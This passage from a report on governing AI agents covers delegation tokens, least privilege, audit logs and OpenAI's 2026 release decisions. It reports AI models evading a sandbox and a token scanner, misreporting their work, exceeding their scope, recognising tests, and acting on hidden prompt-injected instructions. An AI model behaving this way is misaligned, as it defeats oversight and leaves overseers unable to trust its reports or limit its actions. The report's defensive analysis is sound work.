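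Shajari tested a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The agent had a ceiling of $30,000 per order and an effective limit of $10,000.

| What changed in the test | What happened |
|---|---|
| The market entered a state outside the agent's evaluation | The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve |
| The market returned to normal | The agent regained its permissions |
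| The market changed again, under a more tolerant policy | The agent could still trade live, up to $5,000 |
| Another model replaced the evaluated one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The agent tried to use an approval from an earlier epoch | The checkpoint rejected it before it reached the broker |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing |

The system ignored the colour theme because nobody had listed it as something the evidence depended on. It would also ignore a real dependency that somebody forgot to list.

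Shajari designed the framework, the prototype and the tests, so the results show that the program works as intended in those scenarios, not that it would prevent real failures. The tests didn't involve a real broker, which might accept an order just as the agent's authority changed, and they didn't cover forged evidence, stolen credentials or an agent that can alter the control system. Shajari also didn't compare the design with good existing systems that keep rechecking permissions. Recalculating authority took less than four microseconds, but that figure comes from a different configuration and excludes time spent on networks, databases and gathering evidence.

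Marlow can use the main idea without building all this. Each registry entry could list the conditions its approval covers, such as questions in English about current products. If Marlow starts selling in Spain, the old test results are still valid but don't apply to questions in Spanish. For those, the agent goes back to drafting answers that staff check and send, until someone tests it in Spanish.

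### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI restricted one model in 2026 after new evidence about its behaviour, and held back another. The first was trained to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had opened it to a limited group of staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong.

In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then made the public submission. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined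 them when the program ran.

OpenAI paused internal access because its existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. If the alarm was false, the user, who wants the task finished, can let the work continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, though that is open to dispute. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI didn't report the number of replays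 or the share of bad actions caught.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. That report covers only internal use of that model. It doesn't cover OpenAI's cyber evaluations, and agents in one of those broke into Hugging Face the same month. The post says only that "we" paused and restored access, so outsiders can't tell who approved either step or whether that person had worked on the model.

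The other decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved at persevering when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a more persistent model against one that reliably stayed within its limits.

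Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Neither report includes a score or a pass mark, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be more honest than the shelved version, so the resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards.

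OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested, which makes good scores weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Shajari acknowledges that his own proposal has the same limitation, because a valid and applicable result can still be misleading if the agent behaves differently when tested.

The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording doesn't require OpenAI to consult either body or get its agreement. OpenAI could have stricter rules internally, and its shelving of a flagship model a few weeks before launch is good evidence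 that its reviewers can stop a release, but it hasn't said publicly whose refusal is enough to do so.

OpenAI has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This earlier check would suit models like the long-horizon one, which can do damage before anyone proposes releasing them.

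### What developers have to do

The main rules on advanced AI require developers to have a process for release decisions, but none of the three in the table requires them to name a person who must approve each release.

| Rule | Force | What it covers | Does it name approvers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | Who is responsible for serious risks, and how the developer decided to go ahead | It assigns roles, but no one has to sign each release |
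| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | A published framework, which the developer must follow | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | It calls for a committee, but nobody has to sign each release |

The EU code comes closest to separating duties. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and a developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only after judging the risks acceptable. The developer must divide responsibility for those risks among its board, executives and operating teams. The arrangement that the code treats as sufficient includes at least one executive who monitors how the company manages risk and doesn't also run research or product development. This executive sits outside the team that gains from a release, but the code doesn't require their consent before the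 release.

The developer also has to report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This is close to Shajari's idea, except that people have to notice the change and act on it.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their own procedures. Covering internal use matters because a law that covered only public launches would have missed OpenAI's long-horizon model. But a developer could apparently comply with a framework that lets its chief executive approve every release alone, as long as it published the framework and followed it. Developers subject to Illinois' SB 315 should check whether that measure requires them to name an approver, and whether the approver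 must be independent of the team that wants the release.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to its commitment under the White House accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see model checkpoints, source code and training data. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

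Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These terms give outsiders the right to inspect but not to approve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing the agreements, long before Apollo's team could finish its four months of work.

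Reports on 1 December described a stricter proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under shared safety standards, developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. If developers judged their own proof, they would still be approving releases that they gain from.

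## Connecting agents to tools and systems

At Marlow, a system's owner must approve any connection between the system and an agent. The owner must also decide whose authority the agent's credential carries, because that determines what the system can check on each request.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose a customer's order arrives broken, and a support worker tells Marlow's agent to refund $40 on order 7316. The worker may refund up to $100, and her manager may refund any amount. The agent looks up the order and sends a refund request to the billing system.

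If the agent borrows the worker's login, it uses her password or a session she has already opened. The billing system verifies the credential, checks the refund against her limit and pays it. The system can't distinguish her requests from the agent's, or check whether she asked for a refund at all. If the customer's message contains a hidden instruction to refund another $90 on a different order and the agent follows it, the billing system pays that too, because $90 is within her limit. The agent can also open everything else she can, including her email.

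Under limited delegation, Marlow's login service gives the agent its own token. The token names the agent and the worker whose authority the agent is using. It works only for refunds in the billing system and expires after ten minutes. The billing system can check all of this and the worker's $100 limit, so it would refuse a request to change a customer's bank details. It might still pay the extra $90, because that is also a refund. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary permission labels, such as "email.send", don't specify a recipient or a task. Newer tokens can carry structured details, such as the order number and amount, and a billing system that reads them could refuse the second refund.

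If the agent has its own identity, it logs in as "support-agent" with its own key. The billing system checks each request against that account's permissions, which might allow any refund up to $500 because the agent also works for managers. The login identifies the agent but not the person who asked for the refund. The agent could add the worker's name, but the agent writes that text itself, so it doesn't prove who made the request. This arrangement suits jobs that no user starts, such as a nightly search for duplicate charges.

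| What the billing system can check | Borrowed login | Limited delegation | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person asked | It assumes the account holder did | Yes | No |
| Whether an agent sent the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| That person's refund limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the task involves refunds | No | Yes | Only if the agent's role covers nothing else |
| Whether the task concerns order 7316 | No | Only if the token includes the order | No |

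*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents should never impersonate users and should act only under a user's delegation. That works well for the refund. For the nightly search, Marlow would have to treat the manager who scheduled it as the delegating user, which is reasonable as long as someone notices when that manager leaves.

### How an agent exchanges one token for another

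Many delegation systems use OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. One of these standards, RFC 8693, covers token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that suits a particular job. For the refund, it works like this:

1. The worker logs in, and the support software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends her token to Marlow's authorisation server, along with a token that proves the agent's own identity. It asks for permission to make refunds in the billing system.
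3. The server verifies both tokens and checks Marlow's policy on whether this agent may act for this worker in this way.
4. The server issues a new token that names the worker and the agent, specifies the billing system and the permission, and expires in ten minutes.
5. The agent sends the new token with its refund request.
6. The billing system verifies the server's signature, the expiry time and the other details, then applies its own rules, such as the $100 limit.

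The standard leaves the policy in step 3 to the organisation, so a badly configured server could issue a token that is far too broad. It also permits an exchange that leaves out the agent's name, which gives the billing system no more information than a borrowed login would. Cancelling the worker's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which is a good reason to keep the new one short-lived.

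Token exchange becomes awkward when agents pass work to other agents. Each exchange can record the earlier agents inside the new token, but under RFC 8693 the receiving system should base its decision only on the user and the current agent. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents also stay fixed after the server issues it, while the agent's circumstances change. They propose storing every delegation in a central graph, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checking the whole chain at each request. Withdrawing one delegation would then affect the next request from every agent further down the chain. They measured the added delay on large synthetic permission models, so the system's performance in a working company is still unknown.

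### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Press accounts of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, suggest what can happen when an agent works with an engineer's permissions. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

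In a repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. According to the article, the engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which they would normally have needed.

Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson quoted by The Standard called the event brief, which is hard to reconcile with a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving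 the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to blame. Amazon itself said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so in both accounts the agent had more authority than it should have had. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but a person would probably hesitate before deleting a live system. The same excess permission can therefore be more dangerous when an agent holds it.

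Amazon says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but that check depends on the person who wants the work finished. A delegated token without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, whichever account of the incident is correct.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity doesn't need an engineer's login, but this brings back the confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer rights than the agent misuses the agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, illustrates the problem with an agent that handles procurement. The directorate wrote the guidance with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

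In the scenario, an organisation lets its procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, neither of which an ordinary user could do. Nothing triggers an alert, because the financial systems receive requests from a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

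The financial systems checked the agent's rights but not the requester's. A safer rule is to allow an action only if it falls within the requester's rights, the agent's rights and the scope of the task. If a clerk can approve payments up to $1,000 and the agent can approve up to $50,000, payments the clerk requests through the agent are limited to $1,000.

This rule would also have stopped another misuse that the agencies describe. An insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs anyway because it can write to the whole file system.

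Checking the requester's rights doesn't completely solve the procurement case. An attacker who controls the tool can wait until the finance director uses the agent, then insert an instruction while it is working with her authority. The agent therefore also needs limits on what it can do within a task.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register. They advise organisations to apply least privilege and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. For high-impact actions, they recommend requiring a just-in-time credential, which the agent receives only when it needs to act.

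The agencies also warn about stale permissions. In their example, a support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which gets broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and permission again at every request. At Marlow, if a support worker loses her refund rights at noon, an agent that checked them at nine could still make refunds in her name at five, unless the service checked her rights again before each refund.

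The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents. This calls for caution because AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AI developers already go well beyond that when they let agents work on training code, so the advice on approvals is more useful to them than the restriction.

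### Least privilege inside a single task

A permission such as "may use the billing system" is broad, so Marlow narrows it at five levels, shown here for the $40 refund.

| Level | Rule for this task | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Only "read order" and "refund order" | Choosing a more powerful tool than the job needs |
| Tool it calls | The billing system checks every call against the token | Calling a hidden tool whose name the agent has learned elsewhere |
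| Arguments it supplies | Order 7316, at most $40, to the original card | Sending the money to someone else |
| Data it gets back | The order's price and status | Leaking an address the agent didn't need |
| Authority it passes on | A sub-agent that checks the delivery can only read tracking records | A refund by the sub-agent |

Agents often have far more tools than they need. For example, Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can open. It needs only two of them, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

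Agents also don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Hiding the more powerful tool makes this less likely, but the receiving system still has to refuse the call if an agent makes it.

Limits on arguments matter because an agent can do harm by passing the wrong values to a permitted tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that check each call's arguments, including one that also checks where sensitive values came from. At Marlow, such a system could accept a card number from the order record and reject one from the customer's message. The message could still influence the agent's work, for example by describing the damage, but it couldn't authorise a payment to a new card.

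Limits on returned data are necessary because permission to read data doesn't include permission to pass it on. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records locally or use an outside service, which would receive a copy of them. The assistant therefore needs separate permission to send the records to the service, even though both methods produce the same report.

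When an agent starts a sub-agent, it risks passing on all of its permissions. The sub-agent may also receive only a short summary of the job, without the user's original limits. Surapani and colleagues describe a credential that an agent can narrow before passing it on, by adding conditions such as a deadline or a maximum number of uses. The sub-agent can add further conditions but can't remove any. Estimating how far damage could spread through a chain of agents requires a separate calculation.

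Of all these rules, strict limits on arguments take the most work to write and maintain because they depend on what each tool does. Marlow writes them only for tools that move money, delete records or send data outside the company. The first two levels are enough for a tool that looks up opening hours.

### Standing access and uptime

Permissions also need a time limit. A standing credential is usable for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. Suppose an agent instead gets a new ten-minute credential for each task and does 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year. Those credentials are usable for 20 × 250 × 10 = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. That is 9.5% of the standing credential's total, and less if some tasks overlap.

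Narrower permissions reduce exposure further. If the standing credential has 15 permissions and each temporary one has three, the total falls from 131,400 permission-hours a year to 2,500, or 1.9% of the original. This calculation treats all permissions as equally dangerous, though they aren't.

The reduction helps most against a thief who copies a credential and tries to use it later. It helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent gets a new credential for each task and ten minutes is long enough to copy a customer database.

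A common objection is that uptime needs standing access, since an agent that waits for permission while a server is failing may act too late. Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged access, reports that 74% of respondents in its survey agreed. That figure measures opinion, not how many outages standing access has prevented.

Services do need authority that is available at any hour, but they don't need one credential that is always valid. A monitoring agent can renew a read-only credential every ten minutes without human involvement. If it detects that a server has failed, a rule that people approved in advance can give it permission to restart that server, and nothing else, for five minutes.

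The service that issues credentials has to be reliable, because agents can't get new ones while it is down. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Marlow therefore runs a second copy on separate equipment. Marlow also keeps one standing credential for emergencies, which no agent holds. Only the staff on duty can open it, and opening it alerts the security officer.

### Predicting what a task needs

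Someone still has to choose the permissions for short-lived credentials, and a person can't do that for thousands of tasks a day. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether a small language model can choose these permissions by reading the task description before the agent starts work.

The test used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each required some of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a score of 31. The model, which has 355 million parameters, trained on 500 requests and then predicted the permissions for the other 100. In the combined system, the agent received a permission only if both the model and the department's role allowed it.

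| What limits the permissions | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Small model | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The gain over roles is large, but this measure also counts removed permissions that the system should have left in place, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions.

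Under comparable settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, denied a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

Wrong refusals create work for users. At a wrong-refusal rate of 23%, an agent that does 20 tasks a day for 250 days a year would stall on about 1,150 of them. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each one, that adds up to only about 38 hours a year. The greater danger is that users may approve requests out of habit, since they could easily miss a malicious request among a thousand routine ones.

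Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules removed no additional permissions while the small model was working. When Noyan simulated an attacker bypassing the model, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but the department's role included both. Checking pairs as the agent uses them should avoid most of these refusals, though Noyan didn't test that.

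With only 100 test tasks, the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be between 15% and 31%. More importantly, every request in the test was legitimate, and an attacker who can edit the task description can make the model grant more permissions. The 84.4% therefore measures how much unnecessary permission the system removes, but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

### Making extra permission expensive

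Parkinson and colleagues propose a different method, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses, and it can save budget by returning permissions early.

The price per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over every permission the agent is borrowing. The power of a permission, *w*, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent repeats requests. A session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

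In their worked example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read the public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a way to send data out, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A small addition for the repeated request raises that to 14. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six, and uses 93 units in total. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

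In a second task, a public issue contains a malicious instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before it reaches its limit. The system then blocks its attempt to publish because the session already includes untrusted input and private data. The user sees one suspicious request for access to 22 more repositories, instead of 22 separate prompts that he might approve out of habit.

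The figures come from a short simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose, and they present the results as an illustration, not as evidence. Whether real agents would respond to the prices is unknown. The ban on the dangerous combination stopped the leak. The budget gave less protection than it may seem to, since an agent can read a great deal of code from eight repositories in a few minutes.

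That ban would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from working. The scheme depends on every credential coming from the system that keeps the budget, so a forgotten key inside one tool would be enough to bypass it.

### Lasting identities with temporary permissions

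In July 2026, Microsoft advised organisations to manage each agent as a lasting identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and roles for specific tasks, such as drafting a ticket. In Noyan's approach, by contrast, an agent could exist for a single task, with only the credentials it requires, and disappear when the task ends.

When an agent keeps the same identity across tasks, reviewers can examine that identity and an owner can shut it down. But its roles tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a "Reader" role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants the agent broader access than intended. Permissions based on the task don't build up, because each task starts with none. But an organisation that created a new identity for each of 5,000 tasks a year would have 5,000 identities that nobody could sensibly review.

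The two approaches are compatible if an agent has a lasting identity with temporary permissions. Microsoft recommends this, advising organisations to put time limits on roles, tokens and approvals instead of creating a new identity for every task. Noyan's system also uses the role to cap the permissions the small model can grant.

At Marlow, the support agent keeps one identity for as long as the company uses it. That identity only allows the agent to request task credentials. Each credential names the agent, the worker and the run, and expires after ten minutes.

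People still disagree about who should decide what access a task needs. For a refund, a role written in advance works well and avoids the errors of a predictive model. But nobody can list beforehand what Marlow's research agent will need to find out why a training run is slow. Marlow starts the agent with read-only access to that run's records. If the agent needs anything more, it has to explain why, and the system's owner decides whether to grant it.

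## Logging actions so that they can be attributed

Marlow's research agent can now ask for extra access in the middle of a task, so someone has to be able to check later what it did with that access. This requires an audit log that the people and agents whose actions it records can't alter. For any change, an investigator should be able to tell from the log which identity acted and when, for whom, under which approval, on which version of what, and with what result.

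### One change, recorded in two ways

Suppose Dana Ruiz, an engineer who works on Marlow's tests, asks the research agent to repair the refund grader, which rejects correct answers that end in a stray space. The agent proposes a repair, two people approve it, and a service account installs it. The middle column below shows the record of the installation. The right-hand column shows the record Marlow would have if Dana, the agent, the approvers and the installer all shared one login, "ml-tools".

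| Field | With separate identities | With a shared login |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | 88214; 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | The same |
| Identity that acted | grader-installer | ml-tools |
| Proposed by | research-agent, run 2291 | ml-tools |
| On behalf of | Dana Ruiz | Blank |
| Agent's model and system prompt | Bundle 31 | Blank |
| Credential | Valid 14:00 to 14:10, for installing approved graders | A password that never expires |
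| Approval | Change 417, signed by the evaluation lead at 13:41 and Tom Adeyemi at 13:55; used once | Change 417, signed by ml-tools at 13:41 and 13:55 |
| Object and versions | Refund grader, version 14 (hash 9c1e…) replaced by version 15 (hash 47ab…) | The same |
| Action | Ignore spaces at the end of an answer | The same |
| Result | Installed; hash matches the approved file | The same |

The shared-login record identifies both versions of the grader, so it is enough to undo the change. But an investigator can't tell from it whether an agent was involved or who asked for the repair. She also can't tell whether two people approved it or one person approved it twice. If she learns that the agent followed a malicious instruction during the run, separate identities let her start with the other changes from run 2291, perhaps a dozen. With the shared ml-tools login, she has to check all 200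 changes that Marlow's staff and agents proposed that day.

Some fields are easy to leave out of an audit record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording how many times an approval has led to an action, which would expose someone using one approval for two installations. The record also needs the details of each action. A draft internet standard for agent authorisation requires seven fields in each audit record, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these include the requested action without the details that determine its effect. A record could therefore show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

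*When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, suggests testing whether an organisation can identify the system prompt and the legally responsible person within 60 seconds when an agent breaks a policy while staying within its permissions. The time limit is arbitrary. With separate identities, Marlow could find the prompt and Dana's name that quickly, but with the shared login it couldn't find either from the record. Marlow would still have to decide in advance whether Dana or somebody more senior is responsible for the agent.

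### Who writes the record

A record is weaker evidence when the agent under investigation wrote it. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log lists a permission, and the authorisation server shows that an employee approved that permission for the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The three records were written separately and match, so the email complied with the firm's policy.

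For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. In another case, the agent's log records no permission and the server's records for that hour are lost, so an auditor can't decide. Marlow therefore takes the approval field from the system that verifies the approvers' signatures, never from the agent.

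Existing software rarely separates running an agent from recording its actions. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 deployed agent frameworks and found that 13 kept nothing an outsider could check. The other three had only a log written by the same software that ran the agent. In one unmodified run of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, a ledger outside the agent's software recorded four messages, while SWE-agent's own log contained only the last two.

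*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that signs an agent's requests with a credential. It records each request, including those it refuses, and signs the record with a key the agent doesn't have. Refusals are worth recording because a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around its limits. The component can't observe actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file. The agent's own software has to report those, and they are labelled as self-reported in the log.

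### A log that reveals tampering

Even a record from a trustworthy source is of little use if someone can edit it afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of its own contents and the previous record's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a hash chain and also numbers the records so that gaps are visible.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each record is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of the record plus three times the previous hash. The first record uses 0 as its previous hash.

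| Record | Contents | Original hash | Hash if someone changes record 2 from 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 43 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 59 | 62 |

If an attacker changes record 2 but leaves its hash at 43, the record and hash no longer match. If he changes that hash to 44, record 3's hash becomes wrong, so he has to recalculate every later hash too. An attacker who can write to the whole log can do this and leave a chain that looks valid. Only someone with a copy of the original hash, 59, stored outside the log can detect the change. Real logs use a much stronger calculation, usually SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same hash.

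At Marlow the process has five steps.

1. The system that carries out an action writes the record and gives it the next number.
2. That system calculates the record's hash from its contents, its number and the previous hash.
3. It immediately sends a copy to a second store at an outside firm. Marlow's accounts can add records there but can't change or delete any.
4. Every hour it sends the latest hash to Marlow's outside adviser.
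5. Each night a program with read-only access recalculates both chains, compares them with each other and with the adviser's hashes, and alerts the security officer to any difference.

The second store is outside the company because Marlow's platform administrator can edit the main log and reset any login. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that if an organisation operates an agent and also controls its log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

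The chain proves that nobody has silently altered or removed a record since its copy left the company. It doesn't prevent tampering. The administrator could still wipe the main log, but the surviving outside copy would make the loss obvious. The chain also can't expose a record that was false when it was written.

### What the chain leaves out

An unbroken chain can still be missing events that no system recorded. One remedy, described in *Bounded Agents* (2026), is to block an agent's action until the system has committed a record of it to a store that only accepts additions. The paper concludes that every executed action will have a record, but this holds only for actions that pass through that system. An agent that finds an old key in a configuration file could bypass it. The method also prevents agents from acting while the log is down.

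Marlow can find some missing records by comparing logs from different systems. If the billing system shows 503 refunds by the support agent and the agent's log shows 500, somebody has to explain the three missing from the agent's log. If the agent's log shows 505, two of its entries may be false. Comparing the logs can't reveal an action that neither system recorded.

The log also won't record the reason for an action. Computer Weekly gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts and gets stuck on an error. It decides that data on wealthy customers might help and reads it. Nobody intended that, but the log shows only a series of valid requests.

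Marlow could store the reasoning that the agent writes as it works. This often helps, but the agent may not describe its reasons accurately. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 partly because it sometimes misreported what it had done. Logs of people's actions are limited too, since the log shows that the evaluation lead signed change 417 at 13:41 but not whether she read it.

### The Five Eyes guidance on accountability

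Guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners treats accountability as one of five groups of risks. The agencies worry that agents start secondary tasks and sub-agents that operators can't always see. The same prompt can also lead to different actions, so an investigator can't count on repeating a task to find out what happened. Tools may also act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

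For example, a group of agents might approve payments or update records together. One agent plans, another looks up information and a third acts. If the result is wrong, nobody can easily tell which step caused the error or who should answer for it, because each agent has only part of the history.

The agencies recommend keeping one unified log of all exchanges between agents. They also recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, and that developers use interpretability tools, which examine how a model reaches its outputs. The unified log is the most practical of these today. Its records need to connect an agent's work to the task that started it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a suitable format, in which each record has one number for the whole job and another for the task that called the current task. If Dana's agent starts a sub-agent, an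 investigator can follow those numbers back to her.

Attributing actions is harder when the agents belong to different companies. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that both companies then need matching records of what one delegated to the other, and that no single format for these records is widely used. Marlow therefore has to specify one in its contract with the labelling vendor.

In one of the guidance's examples of behaviour risks, an update agent deletes firewall logs for an insider simply because its permissions allow it. The example is just as relevant to accountability. The deletion removes the evidence of what the insider did earlier, and if the only remaining record identifies the agent, the insider's part in the deletion is hidden too. A record in an outside store with the "on behalf of" field filled in would identify the insider and show that nobody had approved the deletion.

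The agencies' main defence is to run agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare what agents report with the system logs. But a misused agent's records can look normal, as in the procurement scenario, so somebody still has to read the log and notice that the requests make no sense.

### Reading 43 million records a day

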